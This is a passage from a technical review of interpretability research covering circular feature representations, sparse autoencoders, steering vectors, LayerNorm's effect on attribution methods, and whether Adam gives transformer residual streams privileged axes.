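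Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the model stores anything between two days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed its prediction by less than 0.02 hours. In sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved toward the center, rather than lying between the two days.

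If the weekday code has seven separate states, its symmetry group contains only seven rotations rather than rotations by any angle. The evidence is strongest for the missing time of day, because there the researchers intervened on what the model predicts. It is weaker for the sensitivity pattern, because part of that pattern came from the model's scores for the names of the days, and researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks activations that a model normally produces. Days are also discrete, so a continuous concept such as color may behave differently.

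### Why a sparse autoencoder finds many concepts instead of one

SAEs also have difficulty with curves because they cannot multiply a latent's direction by a negative number. With one active latent, an SAE can only produce points on a single ray from the origin. If it uses only one latent at a time to reconstruct a circle, and the error must stay below 10 percent of the radius, each latent can cover an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so the whole circle needs 32 latents.

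A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would need only three latents to reconstruct a circle if two could be active at once. With the latents' directions 120 degrees apart, every point on the circle lies on or between two of them, and those two can reconstruct it exactly. But Engels and colleagues point out that the penalty on active latents discourages this solution. The SAE is more likely to learn many latents that each cover a small part of the circle.

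Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) state a general version in *Priors in Time*. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface that has m dimensions near a point x, and the SAE may use K latents at a time. If K is no larger than m and the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, then some neighborhood of x contains two points with different sets of active latents. They call this support switching. It follows only if the surface is curved, since one latent can cover any length of a straight ray from the origin.

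A circle has only one dimension in this sense, so on its own it meets the condition only when K is 1. SAEs for language models typically allow dozens or hundreds of active latents, but those latents have to account for everything in the activation, which can vary in many ways at once. Lubana and colleagues also found that the dimension of activations grows as a text gets longer.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active latents, and counted how many latents each needed to reconstruct curves such as days, colors and temperatures. Adding latents kept improving the reconstructions even after their number far exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. The latents were partly local and partly redundant, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. To represent calendar years,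 most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

Someone who reads such latents one at a time would see a separate concept in each. A latent active for 1907, 1917 and 1927 looks like an odd coincidence, and nothing in its examples connects it with a latent for the 1920s. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents cover the 150 character counts, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. An automatic labeling system could describe both correctly without identifying them as parts of one count.

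Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve closely from their ten latents, of which two or three are active at a time. The practical problem is finding which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues, however, found that grouping by direction failed to separate latents for colors, days and temperature, whereas grouping by patterns of joint activity worked well. Their comparison used only three latents per concept, so it doesn't settle which method is better in general, but it does show that a search based on direction can miss a curve, since latents for distant parts of the curve need not point in similar directions.

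Support switching could also explain why SAEs trained twice on the same activations often learn different latents. A circle can be cut into arcs in many ways, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that each gives an equally valid dictionary. On this view, steering with a single latent often fails because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

### When steering vectors fail

Steering vectors are unreliable even for behaviors that have no obvious circular structure. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews earlier work in which steering helped on average but had no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs, and in which some behaviors could not be steered at all. Braun looked for measurements that predict these failures, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior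 and personality.

The method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of activations, one for an answer that shows the behavior and one for an answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference within the pairs. Braun found two geometric predictors of success:

- **Directional agreement** is the cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Steering was more reliable when it was high.
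- **Separability** measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the line between their averages, relative to their spread. Steering also worked better when the groups overlapped less.

Both measurements would reveal the problem with the months if the training pairs covered the whole year. The differences for "six months later" would point in twelve directions and cancel out, and the two groups would overlap completely because they consist of the same twelve points. If the pairs started only in January through June, however, the average agreement would be fairly high, at 0.64. For the other six months, the same vector would on average point the wrong way, with a cosine of −0.64. High agreement is therefore reassuring only for the range of cases in the training data.

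Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line approximates the model's representation of the behavior poorly. The measurements fit this explanation, but differences can also point in different directions because the questions mix several behaviors or because the activations vary for unrelated reasons, and neither requires the representation to be curved. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that they produced vectors with different directions for the same behavior, which worked about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behavior has exactly one correct direction.

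### How far a single direction works

Many features do behave like directions. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several, including the sentiment of movie reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political perspective. In the weekday experiments, the time of day had almost no effect along the circle but had its own direction, nearly at right angles to the circle's plane. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations along this direction by the same distance as before, the predicted hour changed by one to two hours.

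They also found that the surrounding text mostly shifts all seven days together. They took excerpts from web pages that each ended in a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. Activations for the same day were scattered across texts by 0.65 times the circle's radius, which fell to 0.23 times after they subtracted the average of each text's seven versions. The vector from Monday to Tuesday should therefore work in most texts that mention Monday, but it has the wrong direction for texts that mention Thursday.

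A direction is also a good approximation to a curve over a short distance. The vector from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5). Adding it to February gives a point at 54 degrees, close to March at 60 degrees, though about a quarter too far from the center. Adding it again gives 68 degrees, still closer to March than to April at 90 degrees. Further additions never get past 105 degrees, so they never reach May at 120 degrees. An experiment with small changes could therefore support the assumption of a single direction even though one with large changes would refute it.

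Linear tools can also find the curve if they allow for more than one dimension. A circle lies in a plane, and Engels and colleagues found it using a linear probe with two outputs instead of one. They accept that their features are linear in this wider sense. The plane they found with an SAE at layer 8 of Mistral even worked for interventions at layer 6, where a probe trained directly on layer 8 had practically no effect. Rotation is a linear map, so a matrix can represent "six months later" even though no fixed vector can.

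A concept may also need two vectors, one to represent it and one to read it out, even when it is a single direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Linear accessibility is a stronger claim, that a linear probe can recover each value. If a layer stores m features, of which at most k are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), but linear probes need a number that grows almost with the square of k.

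The vector that stores a feature can also differ from the vector that reads it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with the first vector is 1 and with the second is 0. The probe (0, 1.25) reads "happy" in the same way. Adding the stored vector (1, 0) to an activation raises "cat" by 1 and does not change "happy". Adding the probe's vector (1, −0.75) raises "cat" by 1.56 and lowers "happy" by 0.94.

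## Does the size of an activation carry meaning?

Tools that treat concepts as directions often discard the length of an activation. Cosine similarity does so by definition, and some steering methods rotate an activation toward a concept and then restore its original length. This is reasonable for most transformers, because they normalize the residual stream before each block reads it. The block's computation then depends far more on the direction of its input than on its scale, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes. Some other networks do use length, and a tool that discards it there is invariant to something that affects the network's computation.

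A common method for crediting a transformer's output to its components makes the opposite error by assuming too little invariance. Normalization divides an activation by a number that depends on the whole activation, but the method treats that number as a constant. It therefore predicts that doubling an activation doubles the output, although the real output would stay the same.

### Networks that store order as size

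*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studies gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence one token at a time and store all the information they retain in one state vector. Gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much each new token changes each coordinate of the state.

The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and then had to output the same tokens in order. Each output became the next input. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95 percent of the test sequences without a mistake.

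Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how the state stores the sequence:

1. Each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions that holds only the token at that position. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied one position's coordinates from another sequence's state and checked whether the network output the sequence that this swap should produce.
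2. Each subspace holds a pair of neighboring tokens instead of a single one. They tested this with the same kind of swap.
3. The size of a token's vector indicates its position. This idea came from the gates of a small network, which all closed gradually and together, so that each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. To replace a token, they added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by a scale learned for that position.

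The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the right sequence:

| Size of the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Csordás and colleagues call the code of the smallest networks an onion representation, because the network reads it by peeling off one layer at a time. A simplified version with two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), shows why linear tools fail on it. Suppose the state adds up the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of its size:

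| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| a a | (1.1, 0) |
| a b | (1, 0.1) |
| b a | (0.1, 1) |
| b b | (0, 1.1) |

The four states lie on a straight line, in the order of the table. A linear probe can read the first token, which changes only once along this line, but not the second, which alternates between a and b. The network recovers the second token by outputting the first and subtracting its vector, which leaves (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1). Length alone can also distinguish sequences. The one-token sequence "a" gives (1, 0), which points in the same direction as (1.1, 0), the state for "a a". A tool that rescales every activation to length 1 makes these two states identical.

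The state in this example is still a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token-position pair. In the terms of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, it is a linear representation that lacks linear accessibility. This explains why adding a vector can edit the sequence even though swapping subspaces cannot.

Two checks support the onion account of the small networks. On states of 64 numbers, linear and nonlinear probes designed to read the whole sequence at once failed, while probes that removed each token before reading the next succeeded. The subspace test also worked on equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, so size alone doesn't explain why it failed on the original ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use scale to save space. By their count, the onion code needs only 30 directions, compared with 300 for a code with a separate direction for each token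 at each position.

However, a successful onion edit does not prove that a network uses an onion code. The edit also worked 94 percent of the time at size 1,024, where separate subspaces explain the behavior perfectly. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the edit learning a separate scale for each coordinate, which lets it imitate gates that close at different times. But a vector whose coordinates shrink at different rates also changes direction, so the edit's success in the small networks does not show that size alone carries the information.

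Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, found such a change of direction in a recurrent network that repeats English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). The first phoneme changed the network's state the most, and later phonemes changed it progressively less, as in an onion. But the same phoneme also changed the state in different directions at different positions, nearly at right angles when the positions were far apart. The researchers therefore proposed a spiral, in which each phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates at later positions.

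When Momeni and colleagues replaced one phoneme of a real word to produce a made-up word, the spiral edit succeeded in 72.3 percent of cases, the onion edit in 63.1 percent and the single-position subspace edit in none. The spiral edit has fewer adjustable numbers than the onion edit, so extra flexibility does not explain its lead. The evidence for the rotation depends on how one models the shrinking. Accuracy rose from 64 to 72 percent when a rotation was added to a scale that can only decrease, but fell from 65 to 62 percent when it was added to the original onion formula. Momeni and colleagues also found that responses in human auditory cortex change less with each successive phoneme of a word. They could not use their recordings to test for a rotation or to determine whether the brain uses the change in size.

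Both studies used small recurrent networks that repeat sequences in order. This task suits a code that can be read only from the outside in. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models may face similar pressure to save space, but did not test any.

### What LayerNorm removes and what it leaves

Most transformers use either RMSNorm or LayerNorm, which also recenters the activation. For an activation x with H coordinates,

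LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the average of the coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The standard deviation equals the length of the recentered activation divided by √H. Doubling x therefore doubles σ and leaves the result unchanged. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, explains that the neighboring weights can absorb the recentering, γ and β. Only the division by σ is nonlinear.

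Length still matters indirectly. Each later block adds its output to the unnormalized stream, so an output of a given length turns a long activation less than a short one. For example, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by 5.7 degrees, but the same addition turns an activation of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied the role of activation length in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on the original activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on lengths alone. Probes on the rescaled activations were about as accurate as probes on the originals, and probes on lengths alone did little better than chance, so discarding length loses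 almost no information about these concepts.

The size of an activation can still matter in steering. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations until their cosine similarity with the concept's direction was 0.7, then varied only their length. Making the activations 20 percent longer than the originals reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while steering success changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept. But six of the seven models were Llama or Qwen models, which normalize the residual stream before each block, so the next block receives the same input whatever the activation's length. A simpler explanation may be that the extra length makes what later blocks add relatively smaller.

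*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changing the direction of activations with changing their length, where both changes moved the activations by the same distance. The two kinds of change impaired different abilities. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs repaired 29.9 percent of the damage from length changes and 13.7 percent from direction changes.

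### Direct logit attribution

A language model's last layer multiplies the normalized stream by a matrix, the unembedding, to give each possible next token a score called a logit. Since the stream is a sum of component outputs, direct logit attribution can split a logit among the components. It divides each component's output by the σ from the original run and multiplies the result by the unembedding to get that component's share. The shares add up to the logit, apart from a constant.

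Researchers often read a component's share of a logit as the amount the logit would fall without that component. Suppose component A writes 3 along one axis of the residual stream and component B writes 4 along another, so the stream is (3, 4), with length 5. For simplicity, let normalization divide by the length, and let the logit be the sum of the normalized coordinates, 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

| Removed | Divide by | Output | Drop |
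|---|---|---|---|
| A, scale frozen | 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A, scale recomputed | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B, scale frozen | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B, scale recomputed | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |

Without A, the stream is (0, 4) and its length falls to 4. Normalization then raises B's contribution from 0.8 to 1, which offsets a third of A's lost share. The frozen method also ranks B above A, although removing either has the same effect.

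Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 text sequences. They compared each head's share with its direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. On average, the two differed by 49 percent of the size of the direct effect. The error was 58 percent in a version with additional training and 0 percent in a version from which they had removed LayerNorm. The zero follows from algebra, because the two calculations are the same without the division by σ.

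The error is most serious for components that act only through the scale. Suppose a third component, C, adds 12 along an axis that the unembedding ignores. The stream becomes (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, so the contributions of A and B shrink from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.23 and 0.31. C reduces the output by more than half, but direct logit attribution gives it a share of 0.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons that work in roughly this way. They raise or lower σ by writing mostly to directions that barely affect the logits. A larger σ brings the logits closer together, which makes the model less confident but hardly changes which token it ranks first. The size of the final activation therefore carries meaning in these models, even though no layer reads it directly.

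### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

Replacing σ with a constant in every layer at once breaks a trained model. Heimersheim instead replaced it in GPT-2 Small one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model between steps on about 500 million tokens in total. The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same additional training but kept its LayerNorms. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Across the four GPT-2 sizes, removing LayerNorm raised the loss on a filtered test set by 0.03 to 0.10.

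Later work confirmed that removal is possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalization steps in a model of GPT-2 scale with a different attention function, and the model's loss rose by only 0.0087. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) kept the final LayerNorm to hold the scale in place and obtained losses similar to those of Baroni and colleagues. That method would not help direct logit attribution, because the final LayerNorm causes the error.

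Heimersheim took the small increase in loss as evidence that treating σ as fixed probably does not hide important behavior. The later results give reason to doubt this. A model can evidently learn to do without LayerNorm, but this training changes how it uses length, so the original model may still depend on LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the activation at the first token reaches a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The model without LayerNorm is also overconfident, and removing the information carried by its three main confidence neurons no longer affects its loss. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was so overconfident on a few unusual sequences that its average loss on one unfiltered dataset was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the medians were close.

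### Why attribution patching did not improve

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every activation it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activation. Many researchers blamed LayerNorm for attribution patching's errors, because a small change along an activation's own direction has no effect after normalization, while a large one can have a considerable effect.

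Suppose the stream is (10, 1), and the output is its second coordinate divided by its length, about 0.1. Patching the first coordinate to 0 leaves (0, 1), so the output rises to 1, an increase of 0.9. The gradient predicts an increase of only 0.1, because it applies the rate of change at (10, 1) to the whole patch.

If such errors were the main problem, removing LayerNorm should make the estimates much better. Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to identify the indirect object of a sentence. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching was known to be unreliable. The estimates were no more accurate for the model without LayerNorm than for a model with LayerNorm and the same amount of additional training. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

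This is evidence against LayerNorm being the main cause of the errors in this setting. LayerNorm may still cause some of them, since the retrained model may have developed other nonlinearities that are just as troublesome. The test also covered only one task and one small model.

Attention is another plausible cause. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions that supply the same information. Suppressing one position shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays the same. The gradient for each position is therefore close to zero, even though suppressing both would change the output.

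Edin and colleagues nevertheless found that treating σ as constant when computing gradients often helps. They ranked the words of a text by importance and scored each ranking by how much the prediction changed without the top words. For Llama 3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, their method scored 0.69 when σ was held constant and 0.36 when it wasn't. But for Qwen 2.5 3B, the score was as high or higher on all six datasets when σ wasn't held constant. Baroni and colleagues judged the estimates by how well they predicted individual patches, so the two results do not contradict each other.

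Attribution patching can also become more accurate in a model that keeps its LayerNorms. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradients with rules for passing credit backward through each layer. The correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956 for the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward blocks.

### How LayerNorm hides a component's importance

To ablate a component is to replace its output, for example with zeros, with its average, or with its output on an unrelated text. If the model's performance hardly changes, researchers may conclude that the component was unimportant. Rescaling can produce the same result, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed. If S is the final scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, then, when no later component responds to the ablation,

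change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's share.

In the example of A and B, removing A gives 0.25 × 1.4 − 1.25 × 0.6 = −0.4, as before. In a real model, the logit of the correct token is usually much larger than any one head's share of it, so even a slight change of scale matters. If the logit is 15, the head's share is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21 when the share drops to zero, because the 2 percent increase in everything else offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

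Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, probably because a head that supports the model's prediction tends to write in a similar direction to other components. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens on which its share was largest. The scale fell on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, on 99 percent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, although the head's share was positive. Across models, rescaling made up for around 30 percent of a head's share on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, because the percentages for single tokens were often extreme and they had to cap them between 0 and 100.

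### When a fixed scale is reasonable

Direct logit attribution, which holds the LayerNorm scale fixed, correctly describes how the components' outputs add up to the logit in a given run. It does not correctly predict the logit when a component is missing, because removing the component also changes the scale. For the final LayerNorm, computing the exact direct effect takes only one more subtraction and normalization per component, so there is little reason to estimate it.

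Holding LayerNorm's scale fixed during an ablation helps show what a component contributes apart from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. Freezing is unsuitable for studying confidence neurons because it removes the effect under study.

The approximation is better when the component is small compared with the stream. Removing a component at right angles to the rest of the stream shortens the stream by 0.5 percent if the component has a tenth of the total length, and by 20 percent if it has six tenths, like A in the example. Even the smaller change can matter if the logit is large compared with the component's contribution to it.

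Using one constant for all tokens assumes more than using each token's own σ. Heimersheim reports that in GPT-2 Small, σ varies little between most tokens but tends to be much larger at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. Using an average σ from ordinary tokens would therefore greatly overstate the contributions at these positions.

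## Do a model's coordinate axes mean anything?

A network stores an activation as a list of numbers, and researchers can study these one at a time, for example by collecting the texts on which the 1,512th number is largest. Studying a single coordinate makes sense only if it differs from an arbitrary direction in the same space. A space has a privileged basis if the architecture or the training makes its axes special. The hidden layer of a feed-forward block has one by design. The residual stream would not be expected to have one, but in trained language models it has a weak one, mostly because of the training algorithm.

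### Neurons and the residual stream

Neurons pass through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately. Godfrey and colleagues showed that later weights cannot undo an arbitrary rotation applied before a ReLU. Singh (2026) states a related result in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*: if a function φ acts on each coordinate separately, and rotating its input always gives the same result as rotating its output, then φ must be linear.

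Suppose φ acts separately on each of two coordinates, and applying it before or after any rotation gives the same result. Rotation leaves the zero vector unchanged, so φ(0) must be 0. For the vector (x, 0), rotating by an angle θ and then applying φ gives a first coordinate of φ(x cos θ), while applying φ first and then rotating gives φ(x) cos θ. These are equal for every x and θ only if φ multiplies its input by a constant. Any other function makes the neuron axes different from rotated ones, but this doesn't imply that each neuron represents one concept.

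The residual stream is different. Once LayerNorm's gains and recentering are folded into the matrices that read and write the stream, those matrices can be adjusted to cancel a rotation of it, so little in the architecture favors the stream's coordinate axes. If features point in random directions, each one should spread over all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature's typical coordinate would be about 3 percent of its length.

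### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers first debated this question about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. They concluded that the semantic information lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

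*Network Dissection* (2017) reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe the test in more detail in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they selected the image regions with the top 0.5 percent of its activations and compared them with the regions labeled for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the two sets of regions overlapped on more than 4 percent of the total area they covered. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

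They then randomly rotated the layer's activations. The rotated axes matched fewer concepts than the original ones, although the rotation did not affect how well the layer distinguished images. If most directions were interpretable, the rotated axes would have matched about as many concepts as the originals.

The two results are compatible. Szegedy and colleagues looked at about a dozen images at a time and chose a description after seeing them. Units and random directions can both pass such a test even if units match concepts more closely. Zhou and colleagues could detect such a difference because they fixed the list of concepts in advance, scored the overlap across the whole dataset and counted the matches. However, a unit scores badly on their test if its concept is missing from the list.

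### Oversized coordinates in language models

In large transformers, Tim Dettmers found residual-stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any others. Randomly chosen axes would almost never produce this. Elhage and colleagues investigated the cause in their 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced outliers, defined as values above 6 or below −6.

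They also used kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, while a vector with 99 coordinates of 1 or −1 and one coordinate of 20 has a kurtosis of about 63. If features point in random directions, an activation's coordinates should look normally distributed. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3. A high value shows that the axes are special, but a value of 3 does not show that they are arbitrary.

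Elhage and colleagues tested two possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** They trained a model whose normalization used a single scale and did not subtract the mean. The outliers remained.
- **Limited numerical precision.** Computers round numbers, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as ordinary ones, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was close to 3.

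When all the layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. Only slight tails remained when every reading and writing step had its own rotation. The outliers therefore occurred in the coordinates of the weights and depended on many layers sharing those coordinates. After ruling out other explanations, Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. They had used Adam, which treats each weight separately.

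### Why Adam depends on the axes

Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Adam also tracks how large each weight's gradient has recently been. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, write its update for weight wᵢ with gradient gᵢ as

mᵢ ← β₁mᵢ + (1 − β₁)gᵢ

vᵢ ← β₂vᵢ + (1 − β₂)gᵢ²

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η mᵢ / √(vᵢ + ε).

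Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The constants β₁ and β₂ control how quickly these averages change, η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight with small gradients gets almost as large a step as one with large gradients.

Suppose two weights have a gradient of (3, 4). If we set η to 1 and ignore the averaging, Adam divides each entry by its own size.

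| | Gradient | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | (−1, −1) |
| Rotated coordinates | (5, 0) | (−5, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Rotated step, turned back | | (−3, −4) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Gradient descent takes the same step when the coordinate system is rotated, so it is equivariant under rotation. Rotation can change the direction of Adam's step, because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries after a rotation gives a different result from squaring them before it. Singh points out that Adam is still equivariant under reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Using one shared average of squared gradients for all the weights restores full rotation equivariance.

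This explains how Adam can favor the axes, but not why it produces a few enormous coordinates. Kaul, Ma and colleagues observed in *From Attention to Activation* (2024) that the largest weights in a model act on the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have given those weights unusually large updates. It is still unclear how this begins.

### Experiments that change the optimizer or the axes

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, but both models reached the same loss, so a difference in quality does not explain the result.

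Kaul and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for gradient descent. Their gradient-descent model was worse at predicting text, which weakens this comparison. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, they ran Adam on rotated gradients and rotated each step back before applying it. Together with a change to attention that stopped the first token from dominating, this reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without harming performance.

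Other experiments tested whether Adam benefits from the axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) also ran Adam in rotated coordinates. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16 percent for a GPT-2 model and by 96 percent for an image transformer, but had little effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Rotations that mixed only weights leading into the same neuron did no harm. Xie and colleagues found that, on a rotated GPT-2 problem, Adam did even worse than an algorithm with one shared scale for all the weights.

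Rotation slowed Adam in these studies but did no harm in those of Kaul and Elhage, plausibly because the scope of the rotation differed. Maes and colleagues hurt Adam's performance most when they mixed weights from different layers, and less when they rotated each layer separately. Adam evidently benefits from some of the structure in the usual coordinates, but a model can work without oversized coordinates in its residual stream.

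An optimizer's dependence on the axes can also change which solution it finds. Singh tested nine optimizers on recovering a 40-by-40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. The four that were equivariant under the relevant rotations all achieved errors below 0.3 at some step size, and the five that treated coordinates separately never did. In a transformer experiment, Singh started training from two sets of weights that computed the same function in different coordinates. With Adam, the two copies computed different functions after the first step, whereas with gradient descent their functions stayed the same to within rounding error.

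Most large models still depend on Adam. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models that scored highest on one index, and every optimizer their developers disclosed was a variant of Adam or Muon. Muon is one of the equivariant optimizers in Singh's comparison, although developers who use it still train some weights with Adam. If Adam is the main cause of oversized coordinates, models trained largely with Muon should be less strongly aligned with their axes.

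### Do the axes carry meaning?

A coordinate can be large without being meaningful. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether single coordinates of the residual stream match anything outside the model better than random directions do. They studied 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, including Mamba models, which do not use attention. For each coordinate of one model, they used one set of sentences to find the best-correlated coordinate in another model, then measured the correlation on other sentences. For comparison, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the activations of the model being searched.

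The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference is small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs. De Varda and colleagues found similar differences when they matched coordinates to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and to linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. In every comparison, the best rotation they found did better than the original axes, usually by a wide margin. They call the axes partially canonical, meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

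De Varda and colleagues also compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and the order of their training data. Before training, the original axes had an advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the advantage had grown to 0.014. Training therefore creates most of the preference, as the Adam explanation predicts. They propose, but did not test, that Adam could pass the preference on through the feed-forward blocks. If a few neurons supply most of what a residual coordinate receives, the coordinate may respond to the same things as those neurons.

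Oversized coordinates could account for part of the advantage without being meaningful. A random rotation spreads a coordinate with very large variance over all the new axes, where it can mask smaller signals and lower every correlation. De Varda and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding each sentence's first token, and its last if it was punctuation, after finding that these tokens' extreme vector lengths inflated the results. Coordinates that are large at every token could still have an effect.

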